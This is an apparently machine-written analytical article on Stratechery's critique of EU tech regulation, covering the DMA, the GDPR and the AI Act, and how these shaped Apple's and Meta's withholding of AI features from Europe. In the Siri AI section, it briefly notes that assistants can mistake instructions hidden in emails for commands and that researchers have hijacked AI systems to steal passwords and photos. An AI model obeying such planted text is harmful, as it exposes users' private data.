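# Stratechery's criticism of European tech regulation, including the EU AI Act

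## Ben Thompson, Stratechery and the European laws he criticises

Ben Thompson is an American business analyst whose newsletter, Stratechery, covers the strategy of technology companies. Since 2017 he has written regularly, and mostly critically, about how the European Union regulates those companies. He mainly argues that EU rules make Europe more expensive to serve, and that past some point companies respond by keeping new features out of Europe or, if they are newcomers, by never entering it. The relevant laws are the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets competition rules for the largest platforms; the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data; and the AI Act. They have different enforcers and apply to different companies, so a delay caused by one is poor evidence against the other two.

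Thompson started Stratechery in 2013 and has worked on it full-time since 2014, after jobs at Microsoft and Automattic (the company behind WordPress.com) and an internship at Apple. Each week he publishes one free article and three Stratechery Updates for paying subscribers. On the site's *About* page, he says he has subscribers in more than 85 countries, including technology executives and venture capitalists. He also says that he gives talks for $400,000 to $1 million, but not to companies he covers, which include Apple, Meta and Google, and that he owns no individual shares in those companies. The payments company Stripe sponsors the site, which he acknowledges is a conflict of interest.

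### Aggregators and the cost of one more user

Thompson is best known for his theory of the Aggregator, a company that gains power by attracting users directly, whereas older monopolies did so by controlling supply or distribution. Stratechery's *Defining Aggregators* lists three traits an Aggregator must have. It has a direct relationship with its users. Serving another user costs it nothing extra, because its goods are digital, delivered over the internet and sold automatically. Its cost of gaining new users also falls over time, because users attract suppliers, who improve the service and so attract more users. Google is his standard example, because websites work to make themselves easy for Google to find, at no cost to Google.

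Competition law is poorly suited to this sort of power. Users chose the Aggregator because they liked it, so harm to consumers is hard to prove. Thompson also expects that if a regulator broke up one Aggregator, another would take its place. He wants regulators to protect the small sellers and creators who reach customers cheaply through these platforms, too.

Apple only partly fits the theory. Thompson does not count its hardware business as an Aggregator, because each iPhone costs money to make and ship, but the App Store qualifies at least to a degree. His comments about Apple in Europe rely more on the simpler fact that software is very expensive to develop and maintain (a high fixed cost) but almost free to distribute to one more person (a near-zero marginal cost). In his 2024 Stratechery essay *The E.U. Goes Too Far*, he compared the development cost to that of building a ship or a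 factory.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for a region. Suppose a company spends $900 million a year on an app and earns $1 billion from users outside Europe, a profit of $100 million. Europeans would bring in another $70 million. If they can use the same app, nearly all of that is extra profit, and Europe is still worth serving even if its rules cut the revenue to $35 million. If the rules also require a separate European version that costs $50 million a year, Europe still adds $20 million at full revenue, but at the reduced revenue the company loses $15 million there and would do better to stay out.

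The premise is weaker for AI than for older software because a chatbot in a data centre uses computing power for every answer. A feature that runs on the user's own phone fits Thompson's premise much better.

### The three laws

| | DMA | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Open and fair digital markets | Protection of personal data | Protection of health, safety and fundamental rights from risks of AI |
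| Enforcer | The European Commission | National authorities, with Ireland's in the lead for many US companies | National authorities; the Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models |
| Main dates | In force 1 November 2022; general application 2 May 2023; first gatekeepers' duties March 2024 | Application from 25 May 2018 | In force 1 August 2024; bans 2 February 2025; general-purpose models 2 August 2025; transparency 2 August 2026; high-risk systems 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
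| Maximum fine | 10% of worldwide turnover; 20% for a repeat breach | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches |

**The Digital Markets Act.** Ordinary competition cases begin after the harm and can run for years. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner whom many regard as the DMA's architect, wanted Europe to set the rules in advance, according to CSIS's *Guarding the Gates*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The duties fall only on "gatekeepers". Under the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), a gatekeeper has a significant impact on the EU market, runs a service that is an important gateway between businesses and users, and holds an entrenched position or will foreseeably hold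 one soon. The Commission presumes all this when a company meets three numerical tests:

- EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service on offer in at least three member states;
- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users of that service in the EU;
- user numbers at that level in each of the last three years.

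A company can contest the presumption that it is a gatekeeper, and the Commission can designate a company that falls below the thresholds. CSIS counts seven gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) and 23 services. A start-up with a million European users has no obligations under the DMA. This counts against Thompson's prediction that new companies will stay away, unless they already worry about growing large enough for the duties to apply.

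Disputes over AI features often involve two of the duties. Article 5(2) bars a gatekeeper from combining personal data from a designated service with data from its other services, or using the data across them, unless the user has been given a specific choice and has consented. If the user refuses, the gatekeeper may ask again for the same purpose only once a year. Article 6(7), the interoperability duty, requires a gatekeeper to give other companies, free of charge, the same access to features of its operating system or virtual assistant that its own products have. For example, if Apple's earphones can pair with an iPhone at a tap, a rival's should be able to do so too. The gatekeeper may take only "strictly necessary and proportionate" steps to protect the integrity of its system, and it has to justify them.

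A gatekeeper can ask the Commission to assess in advance its plans for complying with Article 6(7), though the Commission may decline. The Commission can also suspend a duty if, because of exceptional circumstances outside the company's control, complying would endanger the economic viability of its EU business.

The Commission's first DMA fines were far below the maximum. CSIS reports that it fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers tell customers about offers outside the App Store, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and consenting to personalised advertising. Both companies appealed. The DMA also allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which CSIS puts at about €50 million for Apple. That implies worldwide turnover of about €365 billion a year and a maximum fine of more than €36 billion, roughly seventy times the fine Apple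 received.

Compliance also costs money, but nobody has a firm figure for it. CSIS estimates that the DMA and the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, will cost the five American gatekeepers 8 to 13% of their EU revenue. The estimate assumes that compliance takes 1% of their worldwide revenue and that they still run a 10% risk of a fine. If compliance takes 2%, the cost could reach 17%. These scenarios don't show what Apple or Meta actually spends.

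The **GDPR** applies to companies of any size, wherever they are based, that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. To process personal data, a company needs one of six legal grounds. The best known is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Companies often rely on other grounds, such as the need to fulfil a contract or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the user's interests. The DMA bars gatekeepers from using either of those two grounds to combine data across services, which in practice leaves them with consent.

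National authorities enforce the GDPR. When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead. For Meta, Google and Apple, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Other national authorities can object to its draft decisions, and a joint board settles the dispute if they cannot agree. If the Irish regulator objects to a product, it can therefore delay that product across the EU without the European Commission's involvement.

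**The AI Act** sorts AI systems by the risk their use poses. It bans some practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI inside products such as medical devices. These are legal, but their makers must manage risks, keep documentation, provide for human oversight and pass a conformity assessment. Chatbots and generators of synthetic content must meet transparency requirements. Most other AI systems, such as spam filters, face hardly any requirements.

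Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Their developers must document the model, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

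Article 50 contains the transparency duties. People must be told when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. This is the duty at issue with the text watermark in Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Generative AI systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 were given until 2 December 2026 to begin marking their output. The omnibus, which took effect on 27 July according to the National Law Review, also added bans on AI systems that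 produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation in the member states, which had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected".

By postponing these duties, the EU conceded a point to critics of the AI Act's cost. The delay does little to support Thompson's argument about consumer products, because the postponed duties concern job applicants, borrowers and medical devices, and the amendment did not change the DMA.

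### How his view formed, 2017 to 2022

Thompson's early articles were friendlier to EU regulators than his later ones. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for promoting its own shopping service in search results and demoting rival comparison sites. In *Ends, Means, and Antitrust*, published on Stratechery the next day, Thompson agreed that Google was a monopoly and a bad actor, and he praised the Commission for recognising that network effects can lock in a market even when users are free to leave. To understand his later articles, it helps to know that he also distinguished red tape, which protects established companies because newcomers cannot afford to comply, from antitrust, which restrains established companies and helps newcomers.

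Thompson objected to the case itself. He argued that people who search for a product want to see that product, and that Google Shopping was an advertising slot anyway, so the decision came close to forbidding Google to earn money from search. This is a stronger response to the charge that Google promoted its own service than to the charge that it demoted rivals.

Thompson classed the GDPR as red tape. In Stratechery's *The GDPR and Facebook and Google, Intelligent Tracking Prevention* in 2017, he wrote that the law would hurt Google and Facebook but do far more damage to their competitors. Google and Facebook can ask their own users for consent and make most of their money on their own sites, whereas an advertising network that tracks people across other companies' websites has no relationship with those people and no good way to ask. He added that he was not calling the law good or bad,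 and that he found it attractive as a user.

*Open, Closed, and Privacy*, published on Stratechery on 25 April 2018, a month before the GDPR applied, broadened the argument. It predicted that if society punishes companies for sharing data, the platforms that hold most of it will keep it to themselves. Challengers would then lose access, only the giants could build new features on the data, and their lead in advertising would grow. The supporting evidence Thompson quoted was a newspaper report of complaints from advertising firms, which had their own reasons to dislike the law.

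Thompson continued to judge competition cases one at a time. According to the summary of a July 2018 article in *EU*, his site's index of posts on Europe, the Commission "may be right" to fine Google over Android. In May 2022 he thought the EU had got an antitrust case about Apple Pay right, at least for the time being. He was more critical of the DMA. Negotiators agreed on it on 24 March 2022, according to European Sources Online's chronology, and he wrote a Stratechery Update about it six days later. In the public summary, he says the law has "some good ideas" but calls it "fundamentally misguided" and expects it to make things worse for everyone. This too was a prediction, since no gatekeeper would have to comply for another two years.

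Only subscribers, who pay $15 a month or $150 a year, can find out which ideas he thought were good. Much of his writing on Europe is behind the paywall, and the public knows some of his positions only from a title and a one-line summary. In *Apple Price Increases, Apple Intelligence and the E.U*, for example, Thompson (2026) told non-subscribers only that Apple was raising its prices and was not shipping Siri AI, the new version of its assistant, to the EU.

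## Why Thompson says EU rules take property and raise the cost of serving Europe

Thompson made his fullest public case against EU tech regulation in *The E.U. Goes Too Far*, which Stratechery published on 8 July 2024. He made a moral argument that regulators had begun to take companies' property, and a commercial argument that large fines and special European versions of products were making the EU expensive to serve. The commercial argument could be right even if the moral one is wrong.

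### The property argument

Thompson starts with Apple, which collects a commission on App Store sales. The DMA requires it to let Europeans install apps from outside the store. When Apple announced its compliance plan in January 2024, it added a Core Technology Fee of €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million, according to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026). In June the Commission began investigating whether the fee complied with the DMA.

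Thompson answered that iOS is Apple's intellectual property, so Apple may charge for it. He argued that making Apple supply iOS to developers for free, while expecting the company to keep maintaining it, would be "basically nationalizing it". He still found Apple's attitude to developers arrogant and thought it should probably waive the fee for apps that avoid the App Store.

However, Thompson misread a Commission complaint that he quoted. It concerned a fee on purchases made within seven days of a user following a link out of an app, but he took it to be about the Core Technology Fee, which is a charge on installations. In the same complaint, the Commission accepted that Apple could charge for helping a developer find a new customer, but said its fees went beyond what was strictly necessary. The Commission was disputing the size of the fees, while Thompson treated the complaint as a step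 towards abolishing them altogether.

His example from Meta is "pay or consent". From November 2023, Meta let EU users of Facebook and Instagram either agree to personalised ads or pay a monthly subscription for an ad-free version. Thompson accepted that the EU could require an alternative to personalised ads, but he thought direct payment was the fairest one, and that by rejecting it the Commission was in effect taking Meta's property. He cited advertising analyst Eric Seufert's estimate that replacing personalised ads with a subscription would cost Meta 60% of its EU revenue, and he expected completely unpersonalised ads to cost it far more.

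The Commission issued its final decision in April 2025. Munch (2025), in *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*, gives its two reasons: Meta did not offer an otherwise equivalent version that used less personal data, and users could not freely consent to Meta combining their data. Both reasons reflect the worry that charging a fee pushes people into consenting. Thompson had objected that a version without personalised ads could never be equivalent from a business perspective. That is true, but the Commission was comparing what users get, and two versions of Instagram can be equally good to use while earning Meta very different amounts. Thompson's better reply is that relevant ads are part of what makes the product good.

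The Commission also did not require Meta to remove all personalisation from its ads. Its fine covered only March to November 2024, after which Meta introduced a free version that it said used less data. According to the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025), Meta then agreed to let users choose, from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less for ads with more limited personalisation. This may well be expensive for Meta. In its first-quarter results, Meta (2025) warned investors of "a significant impact" on its European revenue. But Meta keeps its product and still sells advertising in both versions, so the product has not been taken away.

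Thompson's last example is Nvidia, whose chips train and run most AI systems. The company spent years building CUDA, free programming software that works only on its chips, and developers' reliance on CUDA now helps it charge high prices. In mid-2024 Reuters reported that the French competition authority was about to charge Nvidia with anti-competitive practices. Thompson feared that the authority would force Nvidia to separate CUDA from its chips. He argued that investors had often punished Nvidia for spending on CUDA, and that its profits were the reward that makes others willing to take similar risks. That is a good argument about incentives, but Thompson was guessing that the authority would seek a separation, and the case came under French competition law, not the DMA.

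Thompson respects the EU's right to regulate a market, even when he disagrees with the rules. But he concludes from these cases that dictating a company's business model, or forcing it to provide a service for free, "crosses the line from regulation to theft".

### What he accepts

The line is hard to apply because Thompson approves of several measures that limit what Apple can do with its own property. Apple used to forbid apps from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and the DMA bans such "anti-steering" rules. Thompson quibbled with the details but mostly blamed Apple for not changing the rules itself. He had long wanted Apple to let apps other than games show a web page with the developer's own payment options.

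A week after the essay, in the public summary of a Stratechery Update, Thompson wrote that the EU "gets it right with Apple and NFC". NFC is the short-range radio chip that lets an iPhone pay at a shop till, and Apple had just settled a case about rivals' access to it. Apple designed the iPhone's payment system just as it designed iOS, so he can't think compulsory access is always theft. His reasons are in the subscriber-only part.

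The most informative case is the App Store settlement of August 2026. Apple (2026) said that the new terms resolved its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and alternative distribution. They took effect on 1 October and replaced the fee per installation with commissions on digital sales:

| How an app reaches and charges its users | Standard rate | Reduced rate |
|---|---|---|
| App Store, with Apple's payment system | 26% | 15% |
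| App Store, with another payment system in the app | 20% | 10% |
| App Store, with a link to a website for payment | 15% | 10% |
| Rival app store or the developer's website | 5% | – |

The reduced rates cover small businesses and some other groups, which together include the vast majority of developers, according to Apple. Apple dropped two other fees and made it easier for companies to qualify to run a rival store. It still reviews every app, wherever users get it.

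Thompson worked out what these rates imply in a subscriber-only post, which Daring Fireball's *Apple and European Commission Reach Agreement on App Payment Terms Under DMA* (2026) quotes. An app distributed outside the App Store pays 5%, so 5% is the price of Apple's underlying technology. Being in the store adds 10 points, taking payment inside the app adds 5, and having Apple process the payment adds 6, for a total of 26%. John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, called the deal a "near-total victory for Apple", since its main rate fell only from 30% to 26%.

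Apple therefore still gets paid for iOS, even by developers who avoid its store, and the outcome Thompson feared in 2024 did not happen. He wrote that Apple was finally facing the reality of lower fees and that the EU "should be satisfied with its work". This fits his principle if he objects to a price of zero. But regulators helped set these prices, which fits less well with his earlier view that Apple may charge what it likes for its property.

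Some of the DMA's supporters think the Commission gave too much away. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite and has its own app store, points out that the law entitles developers to send customers to outside offers "free of charge", and says the 15% commission on such links breaks it. Epic has money at stake, but the law's wording supports its claim. Tsai (2026), in *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA*, thinks the EU "got tricked or surrendered", and quotes a commenter who reads the interoperability duty as letting developers distribute iPhone apps without any contract with Apple. If a court agreed, Thompson's property argument would become relevant again. Xinhua reports that the head of Aptoide, a rival app store, was more positive and said ending the fee per installation could make competition fairer.

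### Fines and engineering as the cost of a region

Thompson's commercial argument starts from software's near-zero marginal cost, which makes even a region with low revenue per user worth serving. He compares software to medicine. Once a drug exists, another pill costs almost nothing to make, so manufacturers sell at regulated prices abroad while American profits pay for the research.

He argues that the DMA changes this in two ways. The maximum fine is a share of worldwide revenue, but a company risks it only by operating in the EU, so the expected fine is a cost of serving that region. Apple has also "forked iOS", meaning that it now maintains one version for the EU and another for everyone else. Thompson gives no formula, but his argument amounts to this rule:

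**Ship if EU gain > EU engineering cost + probability of a fine × its size**

Suppose a hypothetical company has worldwide revenue of 100 a year, an EU profit of 4, and a maximum fine of 10 for a first breach. A new feature would add 0.1 to its EU profit and need no extra engineering for Europe. The company would gain from leaving the EU only if the yearly chance of the full fine exceeded 40%, because 40% of 10 is 4, but it would gain from withholding the feature if the feature raised that chance by more than 1 percentage point. If a European version cost 0.05 to build, the feature's gain would halve and that threshold would fall to 0.5 percentage points.

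These numbers show why Thompson expects companies to withhold features from Europe rather than leave. A single feature is worth far less than a company's whole European business, so a much smaller risk is enough to make the company withhold it.

The thresholds depend heavily on the size of the fine, and Apple's DMA fine of April 2025 was only €500 million ($571 million). The Associated Press (2025) noted that this was smaller than the Commission's earlier multibillion-euro antitrust fines. In March 2024, the Commission had fined Apple €1.8 billion for hindering music-streaming rivals such as Spotify. Gruber (2024) reports that the Commission's guidelines produced a basic fine of about €40 million in that case, and that the Commission added the rest as a deterrent. The table scales both fines to the example, using the worldwide turnover of about €365 billion that CSIS's figures imply for Apple.

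| Fine the company expects | Size, if worldwide revenue is 100 | Leaving pays above | Withholding the feature pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMA maximum, repeat breach | 20 | 20% | 0.5% |
| DMA maximum, first breach | 10 | 40% | 1% |
| Antitrust fine of March 2024 | 0.49 | never | 20% |
| DMA fine of April 2025 | 0.14 | never | 73% |

With a fine like the one in April 2025, the company would ship the feature unless it was nearly three-quarters certain it would be punished. Thompson's argument therefore works only if companies believe they could be fined the maximum. In 2024, Gruber saw no reason to believe that the Commission would hold back from maximum fines, but a year later it imposed smaller ones. European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties groups that supports the DMA, backed the decisions but doubted that such low fines would change the companies' behaviour, in EDRi's *Commission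 slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025).

The rule also treats the fine as a chance event, although a company can avoid it by complying and then face only the engineering cost and any lost revenue. Thompson's argument is strongest where a company can't tell in advance what compliance requires. Gruber calls the DMA's rules "arbitrary and vague", and Apple and the Commission took years to agree on acceptable terms in their disputes. The Commission also usually orders a change in addition to imposing a fine, and the change can cost more. For Meta, a permanent loss of advertising revenue could easily exceed a single payment of €200 million.

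The engineering cost is harder to judge because no public figure exists. Gruber suspects that DMA work takes up more than 7% of Apple's engineering resources, but this is a guess. Apple can't recover what it has already spent on the European version of iOS, so only the additional work on the next feature should affect whether Apple releases that feature there.

### Are his revenue figures right?

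Thompson claims that the EU threatens companies with fines larger than their yearly revenue in the EU. He says the EU accounts for 7% of Apple's revenue and 10% of Meta's. Even on these numbers, the maximum first fine would equal Meta's EU revenue, not exceed it.

The figure for Apple comes from a call with analysts in February 2024, when the company's finance chief, Luca Maestri, said that the EU accounted for roughly 7% of "our global App Store revenue". Snell's transcript, in *This is Tim*, at first had "absolute revenue", which made the figure sound like a share of everything Apple sells. Snell corrected it on 29 March, more than three months before Thompson's essay.

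Gruber thinks the mistake hardly matters, since he sees no reason why Europeans should spend more or less in the App Store than other iPhone users. Apple reports about 25% of its revenue from Europe, but that segment also includes Britain, Switzerland, Turkey and the whole Middle East. His assumption looks doubtful because it would mean that the EU, which includes Germany, France, Italy and Spain, provides little more than a quarter of the segment's sales. Europe's share of App Store revenue was below 11% in 2018, according to market data that researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) cite in a paper on another subject. If Europeans buy a larger share of Apple's devices than of its apps, the EU's share of total revenue is probably well above 7%. In the example, doubling the EU profit from 4 to 8 raises the threshold for leaving from 40% to 80%.

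Meta's 10% figure also covers less than Thompson suggests. According to Pinsent Masons (2023), a law firm, it was the share of worldwide advertising revenue that came from ads shown to Facebook users in EU countries. Meta gave the figure while discussing a dispute over Facebook's data transfers, so it may exclude advertising on Instagram. Fortune (2023) reports that Europe, including countries outside the EU, provided 22% of Meta's revenue in the first quarter of 2023.

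### His predictions, and a study of new apps

The essay makes three predictions:

- **Existing services stay.** Thompson did not expect Apple, Meta or the other large companies to leave, with the possible exception of Nvidia.
- **Fewer new features arrive.** He expected many more cases like that of Apple Intelligence, which Apple had just withheld from the EU.
- **New companies do not enter.** He thought this mattered most, because the large companies would then face no new competition even as the rules made their products worse.

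Apple and Meta have stayed in Europe, and both have negotiated new terms with the Commission. This is weak evidence for or against Thompson's theory, because someone who thought the DMA was harmless would have predicted the same.

Companies that never enter a market are hard to count, and the closest large study covers apps and the GDPR. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect in May 2018. New apps per quarter then fell by 47.2%. The number that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much, which suggests that the missing apps included some that people would have wanted. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that the loss of new apps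 would reduce consumers' benefit from the app market by 32% in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy.

They also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

Researchers at the University of Oxford objected that the study had no control group and had overlooked Google's purge of old apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and it later removed those that did not. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps on one day in March 2018, two months before the GDPR began to apply. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, saw no comparable drop.

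This seriously weakens the finding that the GDPR removed a third of apps. It weakens the finding about new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues show that their number also halved on Apple's store, where Google's purge can't be the reason. Still, the fall began before the law applied, and something else could have affected both stores. A proper control group is hard to find because the GDPR also binds developers outside the EU.

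If the GDPR did cause the fall in new apps, that supports Thompson's early view of the law as red tape that small firms struggle to afford. It gives weaker support to his prediction that companies would build products and keep them out of the EU, because the study describes apps that developers never released anywhere, including the United States.

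## AI features withheld from Europe by Apple and Meta

Between June 2024 and June 2026, Apple and Meta withheld four AI products from the EU, much as Thompson expected large companies to do. Two of the products have since become available there. The companies faced obstacles under different laws.

| Product | Announcement that the EU would not get it | Main legal obstacle | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
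| Meta AI | 14 June 2024 | GDPR | Text-only launch in March 2025, more features later |
| Apple Intelligence | 21 June 2024 | DMA | On EU iPhones and iPads since 31 March 2025 |
| Multimodal Llama models | July 2024 | GDPR | Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 excluded EU developers |
| Siri AI | 8 June 2026 | DMA | On EU Macs, but still not on iPhones in mid-November 2026 |

### Apple Intelligence and the argument with Vestager

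Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features in Apple's operating systems, such as tools that rewrite text and summarise notifications. Eleven days after presenting these features, Apple said it would not release them in the EU that year. It also held back iPhone Mirroring, which lets people operate an iPhone from a Mac, and a new screen-sharing feature. Apple blamed the DMA's interoperability requirement, which it said could force it to weaken its products in ways that "risk user privacy and data security".

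In Stratechery, Thompson called Apple's decision "entirely rational" and gave two legal reasons. The DMA's interoperability duty might require iPhone screen-sharing to work with Windows, and he read the law as forbidding a gatekeeper from passing user data from its main platform to its own new services. He overstated the second rule, because Article 5(2) allows this if the user consents. But he didn't think Apple needed a good legal reason. Given the cost of maintaining a separate EU version, he considered any further investment in it "foolish".

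Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's vice-president in charge of competition, called the announcement a "stunning open declaration" that Apple knew this was "another way of disabling competition where they have a stronghold already". Thompson replied that her claim made no sense, because an iPhone without the new features is worse and Apple had therefore exposed itself to more competition. He wrote that Vestager "should be taking a victory lap".

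Thompson took her to mean that keeping the AI out of Europe disables competition, and he countered that claim by pointing out that European iPhones are now weaker. But she may have meant that the AI itself disables competition. If Apple will offer it only where rivals have no right to the same access, then shutting rivals out is presumably part of its value to Apple, and Thompson's reply doesn't address that.

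Apple Intelligence reached EU iPhones and iPads with iOS 18.4, five months after its American launch. The same update added French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish to features that had worked only in English, according to The Star's *Apple's AI suite expanded to new languages but new Siri still missing* (2025). English speakers in Ireland therefore waited five months longer than Americans, but French speakers in France could use the features in French on the same day as those in Switzerland, which is outside the EU.

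The law had hardly changed in the meantime. Apple had already announced in October 2024 that it planned an April release for Europe, without saying what had resolved its concerns. In March 2025 the European Commission adopted two decisions on how Apple must make iOS interoperable, but neither was about AI. According to the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, they cover nine connectivity features, used mainly by devices such as headphones and smartwatches, and the process for handling developers' requests.

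So Apple did invest in the EU version, under the same law it had blamed nine months earlier. This counts against Thompson's view that doing so had become foolish. The evidence is limited, though, because Apple left out iPhone Mirroring and had not yet finished a rebuilt Siri that could act inside other apps, the feature most likely to conflict with the interoperability duty.

### Siri AI and the Trusted System Agent

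Apple presented Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, on 8 June 2026. The same day, Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) announced that EU users would not get it with that autumn's software for iPhones and iPads. They would miss an app for returning to past conversations, new writing tools, a Siri mode in the camera and a broader version of Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the user is looking at. Siri AI would also be unavailable on Apple Watches in the EU, because they need a paired iPhone that has it.

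Developers in the EU can't test their apps with Siri AI on these devices either. Tsai's *No Siri AI in EU* (2026) quotes one of them, Simon Støvring, who finds it hard to plan an AI app for the world market when he can't see what Siri AI already does. Withholding it therefore also hurts European companies, an effect Thompson's calculation leaves out.

Apple and the European Commission disagree about how much access rival assistants should have to the iPhone. An ordinary iPhone app works largely in isolation, so a chatbot app can't, for instance, search the user's iMessage history. Siri AI can work across apps because it is part of the operating system, and the interoperability duty would entitle rivals to the same access. Apple says this includes reading and sending messages, making purchases, opening files and carrying out actions in any app. It calls this "nearly unlimited access" and says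 rivals could use it without the user's continuing oversight. The Commission describes the duty as access equivalent to Siri's, with the user's consent. The two descriptions are closer than they sound, since access equivalent to Siri AI's would be very broad.

The Commission's plans for Google's Android are more concrete. In April 2026 it proposed letting rival AI services send an email through the user's preferred app, order food or share a photo, as Google's assistant, Gemini, can. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) describes this as the first use of the interoperability duty for AI services.

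Apple's security concern is real, because an assistant can mistake text hidden in an email for an instruction. Apple points out that researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. But Siri AI also reads private data and outside text, and Cory Birdsong, another writer in Tsai's collection, doubts that any assistant of this kind can be secure, including Apple's. Tsai adds that iPhone users can already give an outside app the password to their entire email account. Apple's better argument is that it can quickly repair a fault in its own assistant but not in someone else's. That would justify strict security conditions for rivals, which the DMA permits where they are necessary and proportionate.

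Apple proposed a Trusted System Agent that would stand between the phone and outside assistants and give them the same capabilities as Siri AI in a safer way. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU before phasing in the agent over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

At the time of the proposal, the agent seems to have been little more than a plan. Tsai calls it "vaporware" and compares Apple's request to a developer asking the App Store to approve an app that breaks the rules on a promise to comply later, which Apple would never accept. Kyle Howells, a developer, doubts that the agent could work well. If a user asks an assistant for directions to the place where a friend suggested swimming, and the assistant isn't allowed to search the messages itself, Apple's software has to do the searching and hand over the result. The rival's more capable model then can't be used for the part it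 does well. Howells was guessing about the design, since Apple had published hardly any details.

### The Commission's reply

A European Commission spokesperson quoted by Euronews (2026) said that the decision not to release Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only", and that Apple had simply asked for an exemption. The Commission later added that an exemption of 18 months or more would have been illegal and might have entrenched Apple in a new market, which the DMA exists to prevent. The DMA allows a duty to be suspended only if compliance threatens the viability of a company's EU business, and Apple's statement did not claim that it did.

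Apple and the European Commission disagree about how hard Apple tried. Apple told Reuters that it had given regulators its plans and a technical proposal six months earlier. A Commission official told the *Financial Times* that contact about the agent had been limited, that Apple had supplied only the general concept, and that it had "focused on obtaining a green light to delay compliance". Without the documents, outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate. Apple weakened its own case when its marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, told the French site Numerama that no engineers were currently working on a solution, although Apple promised in its press release to "continue working" on a European release. Both news reports and the interview appear in Tsai's collection.

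Neither side disputes that Apple wanted to launch first and give rivals access later, while the Commission insisted on access from the first day. The Commission is therefore right that the DMA doesn't ban Siri AI. That rebuts Apple's headline, but it does little to answer Thompson, because his argument is about cost rather than a ban, and building a secure system for rivals before launch is expensive.

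Some of Apple's defenders blame uncertainty more than cost. Jack Wellborn, also in Tsai's collection, argues that the Commission won't help companies design compliant features and prefers to judge them after release. This is overstated, because the Commission can open "specification proceedings", in which it spends up to six months working out with the company what a duty requires. It did this for Apple's connected devices and for AI on Android, and a specification decision carries no fine. But Gemini was already on the market when the Commission opened the Android proceedings, so they are not a precedent for settling the terms before a launch.

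### Can iPhone users go elsewhere?

Thompson's reply to Vestager assumed that withholding AI makes Apple more vulnerable to competitors. Gruber questioned this assumption two years later, though his target was the Commission, not Thompson. He asked why Apple would build a special European Siri when the only real alternative for unhappy iPhone users is Android, "whose system-level AI was deemed noncompliant by the Commission a few months ago".

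He went too far there, because the Commission had sent Google preliminary findings in specification proceedings, which take no position on whether a company complies, and Europeans can use Gemini on Android. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) suggests that Apple, like Google, could offer its assistant in Europe without certain extras. Gruber's main point holds up better, because moving to Android means buying a new phone and leaving Apple's other services, and few people will do that for an assistant. Rival chatbots may gain some use on European iPhones while the old Siri remains, but they still lack the system access needed to replace it.

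If few customers leave, Thompson's reply to Vestager is much weaker, because Apple can withhold AI without becoming noticeably more exposed to competition. It would also support his cost rule, because a company that loses few customers by withholding a feature gains little by releasing it, so even a modest compliance cost may keep the feature out.

### The Mac as a comparison

Apple did bring Siri AI to Macs in the EU, and by early October it was answering in French on Macs sold in Europe, according to *Siri AI* (Aymeric, 2026). The Commission has designated four Apple services under the DMA: the App Store, the Safari browser, iOS and iPadOS. It has not designated the operating systems of the Mac or the Vision Pro headset, which also gets Siri AI in the EU.

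The comparison between the iPhone and the Mac is unusually clean because the company, the assistant and the customers are the same, and the GDPR and the AI Act apply to both devices. If either law were the obstacle, Apple would have had to keep Siri AI off European Macs too. The legal difference is the DMA, so it is wrong to blame the AI Act for Siri AI's absence from European iPhones.

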